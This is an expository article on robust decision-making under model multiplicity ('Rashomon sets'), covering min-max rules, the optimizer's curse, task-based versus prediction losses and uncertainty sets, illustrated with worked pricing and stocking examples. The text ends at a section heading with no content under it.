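# Choosing decisions that hold up under every model consistent with the training data

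## Why one best-fitting model is a weak basis for a decision

Many predictive models usually fit a data set almost equally well, and those models can recommend different actions. For example, several models of how demand responds to price may all match a shop's past sales. The shop can set its price using only the best-fitting model, even though the others may recommend different prices. Or it can keep every model that fits nearly as well as the best, work out the worst result that any of them predicts for each possible price, and choose the price whose worst result is least bad. The second approach belongs to operational research, the study of how to optimise practical decisions.

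### From data to a decision

A predictive model is a function that takes things known in advance, such as a price or the weather, and estimates something not yet known, such as the number of units a shop will sell. To fit or "train" a model, an analyst picks a class of candidate functions, perhaps all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain size, and has a computer search the class for the function with the lowest training loss, which measures how badly a function fits the data already collected. The usual training loss is squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between prediction and observation over all past cases. The function this search finds is called the nominal model.

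In a predict-then-optimise pipeline, an optimiser then finds the nominal decision, the action that would be best if the nominal model's predictions were true. In the pricing example in *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025), the pipeline learns to predict demand from price, defines revenue as price times predicted demand, and searches all possible prices for the one with the highest predicted revenue. A review, *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), calls this the dominant approach in many applications. It is appealing because one team can build the forecast and another can use it, but this separation means that training minimises prediction error without regard to which errors will matter for the decision. In experiments on simulated and real data, *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) found that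 the most accurate model often did not lead to the best decisions, and that the model with the best decisions sometimes had double the prediction error.

Cristian and colleagues illustrate the point with two predicted demand curves that have the same mean squared error against the true curve. Multiplying each by price gives two quite different revenue curves, and the price that maximises one earns more in reality than the price that maximises the other. Readers can see which prediction to prefer because the figure also shows the true demand curve, which a shop would not have.

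A class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error rate. The statistician Breiman (2001) called this the "Rashomon Effect", after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose an analyst has 30 candidate variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many will generally have a squared error within 1% of the lowest, each implying that a different set of variables matters. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could give him a quite different decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions) with almost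 the same test error.

Breiman worried mainly about explanation. If models that fit equally well disagree about which variables matter, a scientist should not believe any one of them too readily. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes from this that an analyst could not determine which model generated the data. For someone who only wants predictions, having many such models may be harmless, because they tend to agree wherever there are plenty of data. Decisions are harder because an optimiser can choose an action unlike any in the data, where the models can disagree.

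### A shop with five observations

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. A shop has tried five prices, once each.

| Price | Units sold | Units on the fitted line | Revenue taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 76 | 480 |
| 7 | 67 | 72 | 469 |
| 8 | 67 | 68 | 536 |
| 9 | 65 | 64 | 585 |
| 10 | 61 | 60 | 610 |

The straight line with the lowest squared error is demand = 100 − 4p, where p is the price. Its errors on the five observations are 4, −5, −1, 1 and 1 units, so its training loss is 16 + 25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 44. Predicted revenue is p(100 − 4p), which peaks at 625 when the price is 12.5. The nominal decision is therefore to charge 25% more than the shop has ever charged, for a predicted gain of 15 over its best revenue so far.

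Suppose the shop knows that sales scatter around true demand with a variance of 15, or a typical deviation of a little under 4 units. The standard error of the estimated slope is then √(15/10), or about 1.2, so chance could easily explain the difference between the estimate of −4 and a true slope of −3 or −5. The lines 92 − 3p and 108 − 5p each have a loss of 54, which is somewhat worse than the nominal model's. The first puts the best price at 15.3 and the second at 10.8.

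At a price of 8 all three lines predict 68 units. At 10 the two alternatives differ by 4 units, and at 12.5 by 9, which makes the predicted revenue either 681 or 569. The data determine demand most precisely near the middle of the prices tried and less precisely further out, where the optimiser's chosen price lies. Cristian and colleagues warn that a search over every possible decision easily lands far from the data, where the model predicts poorly. The shop can't check the result in the usual way, by holding back some observations and testing the model on them, because that would test the demand forecast only at prices between 6 and 10, and the shop has never sold anything at 12.5.

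### The nominal rule and the min-max rule

Write c(v, f(v)) for the cost of action v when model f predicts its consequences. The nominal rule uses only the nominal model, f̂. The min-max rule uses a model set U<sub>ε</sub>, which holds every model in the chosen class whose training loss lies within a tolerance ε of the lowest:

$$v_{\text{nominal}}=\arg\min_{v}\; c\big(v,\hat f(v)\big)\qquad\qquad v_{\text{robust}}=\arg\min_{v}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}\; c\big(v,f(v)\big)$$

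The min-max rule finds the highest cost that any model in the set predicts for each action, and chooses the action for which this cost is lowest. For a reward such as revenue, the same rule is called max-min. It finds the lowest revenue that any model in the set predicts at each price, and chooses the price where that revenue is highest. This worst-case figure is the action's guaranteed value, because the action does at least that well as long as one of the models in the set is right. If the tolerance is zero and there is a single best-fitting model, the set contains only that model, so the rule chooses the same action as optimizing for the best-fitting model.

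The least favourable model may change from one action to the next. At high prices it is a steep line, which predicts that customers leave quickly as the price rises. At prices below 8 it is a flat line such as 92 − 3p, which predicts fewer extra customers from a price cut. The rule therefore judges each action by the least favourable model for that action, rather than optimising against a single pessimistic model. It penalises an action more when some well-fitting models predict a much worse result for it than others do. For the shop, this pulls the price down from 12.5 towards the prices it has tried.

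### Why optimisation favours hopeful errors

Even if the errors in a fitted model are as often too high as too low, the nominal decision will on average turn out worse than the model predicts, because the optimiser tends to select options whose value the model overestimates. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will on average expect 0.85 and receive nothing. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this result is general. A decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the best option should expect it to fall short of its estimate.

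The formal reason is Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies to the case where an analyst fits and optimises on the same data. For the shop, let R(p) be the true expected revenue at price p, R̂(p) an unbiased estimate of it, and p̂ the price that maximises the estimate. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat R(\hat p)\big]\;\ge\;\max_p R(p)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[R(\hat p)\big]$$

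The left inequality holds because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The right one holds because no price can beat the best price. On average, the predicted result is therefore too high, and the chosen price does worse than the best price would.

Suppose true demand at price p is 100 − 4p, so the best attainable revenue is 625. Depending on the sample, the shop fits 92 − 3p half the time and 108 − 5p the other half, so its estimates average to the true demand at every price. With the flatter line, the shop charges 15.3, expects 705 and earns 593. With the steeper line, it charges 10.8, expects 583 and earns 613. On average it expects 644 and earns 603. The two slope errors are the same size, but the flatter line is too optimistic about high prices. With it, the shop sets a price far from the data and loses 32 in revenue, compared with 12 for the steeper line.

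More data shrink this kind of error, but they do not help when no model in the class can represent the truth. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with a simple example. A treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line, peaks just short of full strength, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.99, the line's typical error is under 6% of the peak benefit, which looks excellent. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks full strength, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the patient gets none. Applying the min-max rule to a set of such lines would not help, because every line through the origin with a positive slope recommends full strength.

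The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement was calculated with a fitted model, and in 35 that was the same model that had produced the decision. Three papers used some form of robust optimisation. Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could beat a random one. Applying a published method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in the literature. (The original researchers have since established gains using estimates that do not rely on a model.) This evidence bears most directly on the gains that decision-makers promise, since a good decision can come with an inflated forecast. In the refugee simulation,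 the promised gain did not materialise, but nobody was made worse off. The treatment example is more worrying because the decision itself is worthless.

### Where the worst-case approach comes from

Engineering designs can be fragile in the same way. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, describe an arm built of thin bars, optimised to carry one particular load as stiffly as possible. A force a tenth the size, applied elsewhere, raised the measure of flexibility more than 3,000-fold. They redesigned the arm to withstand any small stray load as well, and under the main load the new arm was only 0.24% more flexible than the original. They explain that practical problems often have a large region of nearly optimal designs. Optimising for the nominal data usually leads to the edge of that region, where a small change in the data can be ruinous, while robust optimisation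 searches for a point well inside it.

Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from the statistical decision theory of the 1940s, ranks actions by their worst outcomes. In 1973 A. L. Soyster brought this principle to mathematical programming with a model that protects against every uncertain parameter deviating at once (recounted in Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*). Ben-Tal and Nemirovski regarded that as the most conservative version. They used ellipsoids as sets of possible parameters and showed that computers could then solve several important kinds of problem efficiently. This result, together with faster algorithms, set off a surge of interest in the late 1990s. That left open where the set should come from. *Robust portfolio selection problems* (Goldfarb and Iyengar, 2003) used the confidence regions of the statistical procedure that had estimated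 its market parameters. *Robust Optimization Using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets* (Tulabandhula and Rudin, 2013, revised 2014) went beyond linear regression to machine learning in general. It cited Breiman's Rashomon effect as the uncertainty it was meant to capture, and one of its approaches keeps all models with low enough training error. *Joint Estimation and Robustness Optimization* (Zhu, Xie and Sim, 2022) defined the set by its distance from the lowest loss. The user sets a cost target, and the method finds the largest distance at which some decision still meets it. In 2025 Cristian and colleagues applied the min-max rule to decisions that themselves change the outcome, as a price changes demand. Work in 2026 has concentrated on decision trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cut the time and memory needed to approximate the set of near-optimal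 trees by orders of magnitude. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) extended the 2022 method to find decisions that meet their targets under every tree in such a set.

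## Which models and which loss define the set

A model set depends on three choices: the class of candidate models $\mathcal F$, the training loss $\mathcal E$ and the tolerance $\epsilon$. In symbols, the set is

$$\mathcal U_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathcal E(f)\le\beta+\epsilon\},\qquad \beta=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathcal E(f)$$

Here β is the nominal model's loss. Cristian and colleagues add the tolerance as a fixed amount, as in the formula, while many papers on decision trees state it as a percentage of β. The choice of models and the choice of loss can matter more than the size of the tolerance.

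A straight line can be written as a + b(p − 8), where a is the predicted number of units sold at a price of 8 and b is the slope. Its squared error on the shop's five observations is 44 + 5(a − 68)² + 10(b + 4)². With a tolerance of 10, the set is an ellipse centred on the nominal line, and the two alternatives 92 − 3p and 108 − 5p lie on its edge. At a price of 12.5, the least favourable line in the ellipse predicts sales of 45.3 units, for a revenue of 566, compared with 625 for the nominal line.

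### What the class rules out

A class of straight lines excludes almost every possible demand curve. It forces the trend between 6 and 10 to continue at 12.5, where the shop has no sales data. Suppose the class instead contains every curve that stays at or above zero. Many of these curves pass through all five points, so the lowest loss is zero, and with zero tolerance the set contains exactly the curves that pass through all five. At an untried price, these curves can take any value at or above zero. For example, one drops to zero at 12.5 and another at 9.5. Every untried price therefore has a guaranteed revenue of zero, and the rule picks the best price the shop has tried, which is 10.

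The shop might also assume that demand never rises with price. Sales at a price of 12.5 can then be at most 61 units, the number sold at a price of 10. The assumption sets no lower limit, though, because a demand curve can still fall to zero at a price just above 10.

A limit on how steeply demand can fall does provide a lower bound. If demand falls by at most 15 units for each unit of price, then sales at 12.5 are at least 61 − 15 × 2.5 = 23.5 units, and revenue is at least 293.75. The rule still charges 10, because just above that price each extra unit of price brings in about 61 from the remaining buyers but could lose 15 × 10 = 150 in sales. A tighter limit would not change this as long as the class still contains a curve through all five points. Sales fell by 13 units between the prices of 6 and 7, so the limit must be at least 13 and the possible loss at least 130.

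| Class of demand curves | Lowest sales at 12.5, tolerance 0 | Lowest sales at 12.5, tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 50 | 45.3 |
| Any curve with a slope of at most 15 | 23.5 | 20.3 |
| Any curve that never rises | 0 | 0 |
| Any curve | 0 | 0 |

Raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 lowers the floor by 3 to 5 units, while changing the class can lower it by 25 or 50. More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Even if the shop sold at the same five prices for ten years and learned demand there almost exactly, the floor at 12.5 under the slope limit would still be 37.5 units below sales at a price of 10. A few weeks at a price of 12 would help much more, by bringing the floor to within 7.5 units of sales at that price.

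Assumptions about the model class mostly determine the answer far from the data. The five observations can't justify the limit of 15. A limit of 20 fits them just as well and lowers the floor to 11 units. The limit has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from experience with similar products.

A rich class weakens the guarantee even for cases in the data, because the loss is a total and a model can concentrate its error in one place. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, worked out how far this can go. If the loss is the average squared error over n forecasts, two models in the set can differ on a single forecast by up to

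$$2\sqrt{n(\beta+\epsilon)}$$

and some pair of models reaches this bound if the class is rich enough. Suppose every model in the set has a typical error of at most 5 units over 10,000 forecasts. Two of them could still differ by 1,000 units on one forecast. Large neural networks can be this flexible in principle. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a model, but the min-max rule looks for the least favourable model in the set, however odd it is.

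Enlarging the class can also remove models from the set. The lowest loss is 44 for straight lines but zero for all curves. With a tolerance of 10, the set for all curves includes only those with a loss of 10 or less, which excludes the line 100 − 4p. A percentage tolerance is even stricter, since 5% of zero is zero and only curves with zero loss remain. An analyst who moves to a more flexible class therefore can't assume that the new guarantee is just a more cautious version of the old one, because the new set may contain quite different models.

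### Prediction error, likelihood and the cost of past decisions

Squared error counts a miss of 5 units the same wherever it occurs. A common alternative is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. If sales are normally distributed around demand with a known variance, it equals the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus a constant. With the shop's variance of 15, a tolerance of 10 in squared error corresponds to a third of a unit of log-likelihood, so both tolerances define the same set of models.

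The sets differ when the noise has another shape. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, the likelihood penalises a miss of 5 units about four times as heavily when the model predicts 20 sales as when it predicts 80. A likelihood can also score a model that predicts a whole distribution of sales.

Cristian and colleagues use a task-based loss, which measures a model's error in the cost of past decisions. Let v<sub>n</sub> be the action taken in past case n, x<sub>n</sub> the known circumstances, such as the weather, and z<sub>n</sub> the outcome. The loss is

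$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(c\big(v_n,f(x_n,v_n)\big)-c\big(v_n,z_n\big)\Big)^2$$

For each past case, it compares the cost that the model would have predicted for the action with the cost that followed.

In the pricing example, this multiplies each error in units by the price, so an error at a price of 10 counts almost three times as much as the same error at a price of 6. The best line becomes roughly 96.8 − 3.6p, the nominal price rises from 12.5 to 13.4, and predicted revenue rises to 648. The task-based loss moves the decision further from the data. It gives more weight to errors that cost more money, but it measures errors only at prices the shop has tried.

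### When the average cost is not the cost of the average

Cristian and colleagues call it "crucial" to define the set with the task-based loss because some costs are not linear in the uncertain quantity. Revenue is price times sales, so a good forecast of average sales is enough to estimate expected revenue. Stocking costs, however, are not linear in demand. Suppose a shop pays 2 for each unit it stocks and loses 10 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand is 40 or 80 with equal probability, so it averages 60.

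| Units stocked | Cost if demand is exactly 60 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 280 | 280 |
| 60 | 120 | 220 |
| 80 | 160 | 160 |

A shop that plans for average demand stocks 60 units, expects a cost of 120 and pays 220 on average. Stocking 80 would cost it 160. Its forecast of average demand is exactly right, but treating that average as certain is a mistake because a shortage of 20 units costs far more than 20 unsold units.

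Training with squared error leads a model towards the average, 60, while the task-based loss leads it towards whatever number gives the right expected cost. For a stock of 60 that number is 70, because 60 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 220. For a stock of 80 it is 80, and in general it is 40 plus half the stock. Cristian and colleagues prove that such a number always exists within the range spanned by the possible outcomes if the cost varies continuously with the outcome. The number changes with the stock even though demand does not, so it isn't really a forecast of demand.

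Bonasera and Pisinger deal with the same problem without changing the loss. They fit regression trees by squared error plus a penalty for each split. A tree sorts a new case into a group of past cases, and they compute the expected cost from all the outcomes in that group rather than from their mean. They warn that using the mean can understate a cost that curves upwards, which can make a decision appear robust when it is not. In the stocking example, a tree that kept both outcomes, 40 and 80, would lead the shop to stock 80. Cristian and colleagues therefore show that a forecast of the mean is inadequate for non-linear costs, but they don't show that the set needs a task-based loss, because models that predict distributions also solve the problem.

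Their experiments are consistent with this. In a pricing simulation with zero tolerance, their method earned about as much as one that forecast demand in the ordinary way. In an electricity-scheduling task where shortages and surpluses had different costs, they trained the same type of network once on squared error and once on cost. Training on squared error gave a median cost of 0.588, and training on cost gave 0.339. But the squared-error version was a weak baseline because it scheduled exactly the average demand it predicted. A stronger baseline would have forecast the full distribution of demand and then chosen the cheapest schedule for that distribution.

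An analyst could also skip the forecast and train a model to predict the cost of each action directly. This gives the right target even when costs are non-linear, but the model then has to learn arithmetic the shop already knows, such as how to convert a shortage into a cost. That requires a richer model class, which again weakens the guarantees far from the data. When Cristian and colleagues compared the two approaches on a stocking problem with the same base model, ordinary demand forecasting led to lower costs than direct cost prediction.

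### Actions that change the outcome

In the stocking example, demand doesn't depend on how much the shop orders. Researchers call this exogenous uncertainty. If the shop records that customers wanted 80 units last Tuesday, it can work out what any order would have cost that day. Researchers can therefore train a model on the quality of its decisions. For each past case, they find the decision the model would have recommended and calculate its cost from the recorded outcome. Tan, Mao and colleagues describe this in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* as training the predictor "through the downstream optimization problem itself".

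With prices this is impossible, because the price affects demand (endogenous uncertainty). The shop knows that it sold 67 units at a price of 8, but not how many it would have sold on the same day at 12.5. Such unobserved results are called counterfactuals. The task-based loss of Cristian and colleagues avoids them by scoring only the actions the shop took.

This makes the loss computable, but a model may match every past revenue figure and still be badly wrong about the price it recommends. A set of models is therefore still needed with the task-based loss.

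The set protects against this problem only if the effect of price can be learned from the data. Suppose the manager charged 10 on days when a festival filled the town, and no one recorded the festivals. High prices would then coincide with high demand, and every well-fitting model would underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. Expanding the set might not help, because the models would share the error. Cristian and colleagues rule this out by assuming that past actions depend only on recorded information, and that each outcome depends only on the action and the recorded circumstances. Companies that set prices by experience may not satisfy this assumption, but setting prices at random for a while would satisfy it.

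### The case for ordinary prediction loss

Statisticians have studied squared error and likelihood for a century. For a linear model with normal noise, the parameters whose squared error is within a given tolerance of the minimum form a standard confidence region, so an analyst can link the tolerance to a confidence level.

Squared error is also easier to minimise than the task-based loss. For a linear model, it is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the parameters, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the minimum, and the model set is an ellipsoid. The task-based loss lacks this shape when the cost is non-linear. Suppose the shop stocked 60 units and demand was 80, giving a cost of 320. Every forecast up to 60 implies a cost of 120, so the loss stays at 40,000. Above 60, the loss falls to zero at a forecast of 80 and then rises again. A search that starts from a forecast of 50 stops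 there because the loss is flat. Cristian and colleagues give an exact method for costs built from linear pieces, but it becomes impractical as the data grow. Their faster sampling method may miss the minimum, in which case β is too high and the set is larger than the analyst intended.

The task-based loss can also discard useful information. If the shop has always stocked 80 units, every recorded cost is 160. Any model that predicts demand of 80 or less reproduces these costs perfectly, including one that predicts zero demand. Squared error would have used the recorded demand and kept the forecasts near 60. The difference would matter if the shop later had to choose among smaller orders, perhaps because it had less storage space.

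A set based on prediction loss can also serve several decisions. For example, a shop can use the same demand models for pricing, stocking and staffing. With a task-based loss, each decision needs its own set, and the shop has to retrain its models whenever the cost of a shortage changes.

Tan and colleagues summarise earlier work that compared fitting a single model before optimising with training it on the decision itself. If the model class contains the truth and there are plenty of data, fitting first tends to lose less relative to the best possible decision. If the class does not contain the truth, training on the decision can do better, because it uses the model's limited flexibility to reduce the errors that affect the decision. These results do not directly cover sets of models. For linear costs such as revenue, ordinary squared error seems a sensible default. For stocking, the choice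 is between the task-based loss and a model that predicts the distribution of demand, which is easier to reuse.

### Finding the models and measuring their disagreement

For linear models, a formula gives the set. For other classes, finding the set requires a search, and most of the available tools serve a different purpose. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, see having many equally accurate models as an opportunity to choose a simpler or fairer one. The min-max rule, however, requires the whole set, or at least its least favourable members.

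Small decision trees are the best-studied case. They are easy to read, but with 20 yes-or-no variables there are about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> trees of depth four. The PRAXIS algorithm of Heile and colleagues searches for trees that sort cases into two categories. Its loss counts the misclassified cases and adds a penalty for each leaf, or end point. The search begins with a loss budget, such as 3% above the lowest loss. For every question that could come first, a fast approximate method builds a good tree on each side of the split. If the combined loss exceeds the budget, the search drops that question. Otherwise, it explores the left side with the budget that remains after subtracting the loss on the right, then does the same for the right side. When it finds a better subtree on one side, it increases the budget for the other.

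On a data set about customers leaving a company, with 472 yes-or-no variables, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while an exact method took nearly 35 hours. Where Heile and colleagues could compare its results with the complete set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. They conclude that the missing trees are unlikely to affect later uses. This seems reasonable for choosing a good tree or averaging over many, but less so for a worst-case rule. A missing tree could be the least favourable one, which would make the guaranteed value too optimistic.

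On the same data, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that beat the best tree from an earlier approximate method. But the trees can disagree less than their number suggests. Bonasera and Pisinger point out that two trees lead to the same decision for a new case if they group it with the same past cases, however much they differ elsewhere.

In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extended the search to several classes of model at once, including single trees, boosted trees (sums of many small trees), neural networks and linear models. They drew 8,000 random settings for each class and looked for those with a loss within 5% of the best. To avoid training thousands of models, their algorithm predicts the loss of each untried setting from the results so far, with a margin of error. It then trains the model that should most reduce the uncertainty about which setting is best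 and which are within the 5% limit.

Their results show how models can drop out of the set when the class grows. They compared their sets with sets of only optimised decision trees. On data about breast cancer and car evaluations, none of these trees came within 5% of the lowest loss from any class. Models in the tree-only sets tended to disagree more about individual cases, partly because the best tree was less accurate and a 5% margin on a higher loss admits more models. On the COMPAS data about criminal reoffending, the mixed set was more accurate and its models also disagreed more. Using a single class can therefore overstate or understate the disagreement among good models.

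The method can underestimate, but never overestimate, the worst case over the model class, because it includes only models that ordinary training produces under some setting. Ordinary training looks for a good fit, so the class might contain a model with the same loss but much more pessimistic predictions that training never produces.

How much good models disagree depends heavily on the task. Albini and colleagues trained 19 types of neural network on 11 sets of time series and kept the models within 5% of the lowest error. For about 80% of the predicted changes from one period to the next, at least one model predicted a rise and another a fall. This measure is strict, because it counts a tiny rise and a tiny fall as disagreement, even if only one model among hundreds differs from the rest. On average, though, 20% of the models disagreed with the majority. In one forecast of electricity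 demand in Queensland, 165 models predicted an evening peak and 167 predicted a peak the following morning, a difference that would matter to a power company scheduling its generators.

By contrast, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models with different scoring rules for predicting reoffending all made the same prediction in nearly 70% of cases. They disagreed mainly about people close to the cutoff. However, two models can give someone quite different risk scores and still make the same yes-or-no prediction. Both studies also tested the models on cases much like those in the training data, so their figures may understate the disagreement about an untried action.

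## Sets of models, sets of outcomes and sets of distributions

Researchers often describe robust optimisation as a game in which the decision-maker picks an action and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst case from a permitted set. Under the min-max rule, the adversary picks a model. In other versions, it picks a number, an outcome or a probability distribution. The mathematics is similar, but the guarantees cover different things.

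### The robust counterpart

Suppose an optimisation problem has constraints that depend on unknown parameters u. Its robust counterpart, in the form that Bertsimas and colleagues give, requires every constraint to hold for every parameter value in an uncertainty set:

$$\min_v\; g_0(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(v,u_i)\le 0\;\;\text{for all }u_i\in\mathcal U_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The objective g<sub>0</sub> contains nothing uncertain, but this loses no generality. An uncertain cost can move into a constraint with the help of an extra variable t, which turns the min-max rule into

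$$\min_{v,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad c\big(v,f(v)\big)\le t\;\;\text{for all }f\in\mathcal U_\epsilon$$

The min-max rule is therefore a robust counterpart whose unknown parameter is a function. If a few coefficients describe each model, those coefficients can be the parameter instead. For the shop's straight-line models, the uncertainty set is the ellipse of pairs (a, b) whose loss is within the tolerance.

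An analyst can also evaluate every model at the case at hand, which turns the set of functions into a set of numbers. With a tolerance of 10, the shop's lines predict between 66.6 and 69.4 units at a price of 8, and between 45.3 and 54.7 at 12.5. When the action doesn't affect the outcome, as in stocking, the analyst can compute this range once and then solve an ordinary robust problem. In pricing, the range depends on the price chosen.

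That change matters more than the width of the range. With a tolerance of 10, the max-min price is about 10.9. If the shop instead subtracted a fixed margin of 5 units from predicted demand at every price, its chosen price would fall only from 12.5 to 11.9, even though this margin is wider than the model set's at every price from 6 to 12.5. A fixed margin penalises familiar and unfamiliar prices alike, so it gives the shop less reason to stay near its data.

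### Adding the noise in a single outcome

The shop's models predict average sales. Even if true demand at 12.5 were exactly 50, sales on a given day would typically differ from it by almost 4 units. The guaranteed revenue of 566 at that price is therefore a floor on expected revenue, and a single day's takings could be lower. This is good enough for a shop that cares about its income over a year, but not if a constraint must hold on a particular day, for example because the shop has promised to fill every order.

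Tulabandhula and Rudin deal with this by splitting each outcome into the prediction of the best-in-class model and a residual, the remaining error. They take the lowest and highest predictions of any model in the set and widen the interval by a residual band E on each side:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}f(x)-E,\;\;\max_{f\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}f(x)+E\Big]$$

The width of the band depends on the paper's Assumption A, which requires the decision-maker to know a width E and a probability δ<sub>e</sub> such that an outcome lies within E of the best-in-class prediction with probability at least 1 − δ<sub>e</sub>. Some such pair always exists, because a band that includes every possible outcome works with δ<sub>e</sub> = 0, but the decision-maker must know a pair with E small enough to be useful. Nobody observes the best-in-class model's residuals, so in practice an analyst would probably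 estimate them from the nominal model's errors on fresh cases.

If the scatter in the shop's sales is normally distributed, a band of 10 units gives δ<sub>e</sub> = 0.01. The range at 12.5 then grows from 45.3–54.7 to 35.3–64.7, so most of its width comes from noise. For cases like those in the data, the model class doesn't have to be correct, because a crude class just needs a wider band.

Now suppose that the tolerance is large enough for a coverage of at least 1 − δ, which Tulabandhula and Rudin ensure with a formula from learning theory, and that the decision depends on m predictions. They prove that the robust decision satisfies its constraints with probability at least

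$$(1-\delta)(1-\delta_e)^m$$

The first factor is the probability that the set of models contains the best-in-class model. If it does, each of that model's predictions lies between the lowest and highest predictions in the set. The second factor is the probability that all m outcomes also fall within E of the best-in-class model's predictions. If both happen, the outcomes lie in the uncertainty set, and the decision satisfies the constraints for everything in that set.

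With δ = 0.05 and δ<sub>e</sub> = 0.01, the bound is 94% for one prediction, 86% for ten and only 35% for a hundred. Restoring it to 90% for a hundred predictions requires a δ<sub>e</sub> of about 0.0005. With normal noise, the shop could achieve this by widening its band from 10 units to 13.4, but noise with more extreme values would require a much wider band. The true chance of success can be higher than the bound, because a decision may satisfy its constraints even when an outcome falls outside the set. The bound describes how often the whole procedure succeeds, including data collection, so a shop with an unusually misleading sample has a lower chance of success than the bound suggests.

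A single band E is wasteful if some cases are much noisier than others. Tulabandhula and Rudin also propose fitting two sets of models, for example one for the 5th percentile of the outcome and one for the 95th. The interval runs from the lowest 5th percentile that any good model predicts to the highest 95th, with an allowance for percentiles that the class can't represent. They consider this the most natural of their constructions, but its guarantee is weaker. With the same values of δ and δ<sub>e</sub>, it is 78% for one prediction, and for twelve or more it falls below zero and so guarantees nothing.

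### Separate intervals and joint predictions

When a decision depends on several predictions, Tulabandhula and Rudin give each one its own interval and let the adversary choose a value from each interval independently. The resulting product set includes combinations of values that no single model in the set of models predicts.

Suppose the shop has two branches with the same demand curve, one charging 6 and the other 10, and ignore the residual band. With a tolerance of 10, the lines in the set predict 73.6 to 78.4 units at the first branch and 57.6 to 62.4 at the second. If the adversary can take the low end of both intervals, total revenue falls to 1,017. But the only line that predicts both low values has a loss 30 above the minimum, so it is outside the set. The lowest total that any line in the set predicts is 1,032, compared with 1,056 for the nominal line. Treating the branches separately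 raises the allowance for model error from 24 to 39.

The product set is no more conservative than the joint set if each prediction appears in its own constraint. If each branch has to cover its own rent, for example, the adversary can use one line against the first branch and another against the second, even when it must choose from the joint set. Bertsimas and colleagues state this as a general property of the robust counterpart. The product set is more conservative only when several predictions enter the same constraint or total, as they do in most portfolios and supply plans.

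### Sets of outcomes around one model

Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, fit one model and let the adversary choose the outcome. For a case with known circumstances x, their set contains every outcome y whose loss against the nominal model's prediction is at most a radius ρ:

$$\mathcal U(x)=\{y:\ \ell\big(y,\hat f(x)\big)\le\rho\}$$

This definition resembles that of a model set, except that it fixes the model and varies the future outcome, instead of fixing the past outcomes and varying the model. With squared error, the set is an interval around a single prediction, or a ball around a vector of several predictions.

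To find the radius, the analyst computes the loss on N cases not used in training and sorts the results. If the radius is the i-th smallest loss, a new case exceeds it with probability at most 1 − i/(N + 1). With 99 cases, the 90th smallest loss gives a 90% guarantee. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, and a poor model only makes the radius larger. Bertsimas and Boucher contrast this with an earlier method based on learning theory, which would need at least 240,000 validation cases for the same guarantee.

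The radius combines model error and noise, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. A model set with a suitable tolerance can shrink towards the best-in-class model, while a set of outcomes can only shrink until noise alone determines its size.

Bertsimas and Boucher tested their sets on synthetic data, including a task of dividing money among five assets whose returns depended on ten known features. With 5,000 training cases and little noise, a 90% guarantee required an average radius of 0.29, compared with 2.14 for a classical ellipsoid that ignored the features. With heavy noise, their radius was larger than the classical one, 2.45 against 2.18. It fell to 1.86 when they also trained the model to predict how noisy each case would be. These tighter guarantees assume that the returns are independent once the features are known, which is doubtful for real assets.

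Their stocking experiment is less convincing because the benchmark was apparently weaker than it should have been. Demand was either 1 or 10 units. Each unit ordered cost 1, each unit of shortage 6 and each leftover unit 2. At the 90% level and the highest noise, they reported an average worst-case cost of 15.8 for their method, compared with 28.0 for the benchmark, a set of distributions that ignored the features. But an order of 7.75 units costs 21.25 whichever demand occurs, so 28.0 can't be the lowest worst-case cost.

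### Conformal sets and their shape

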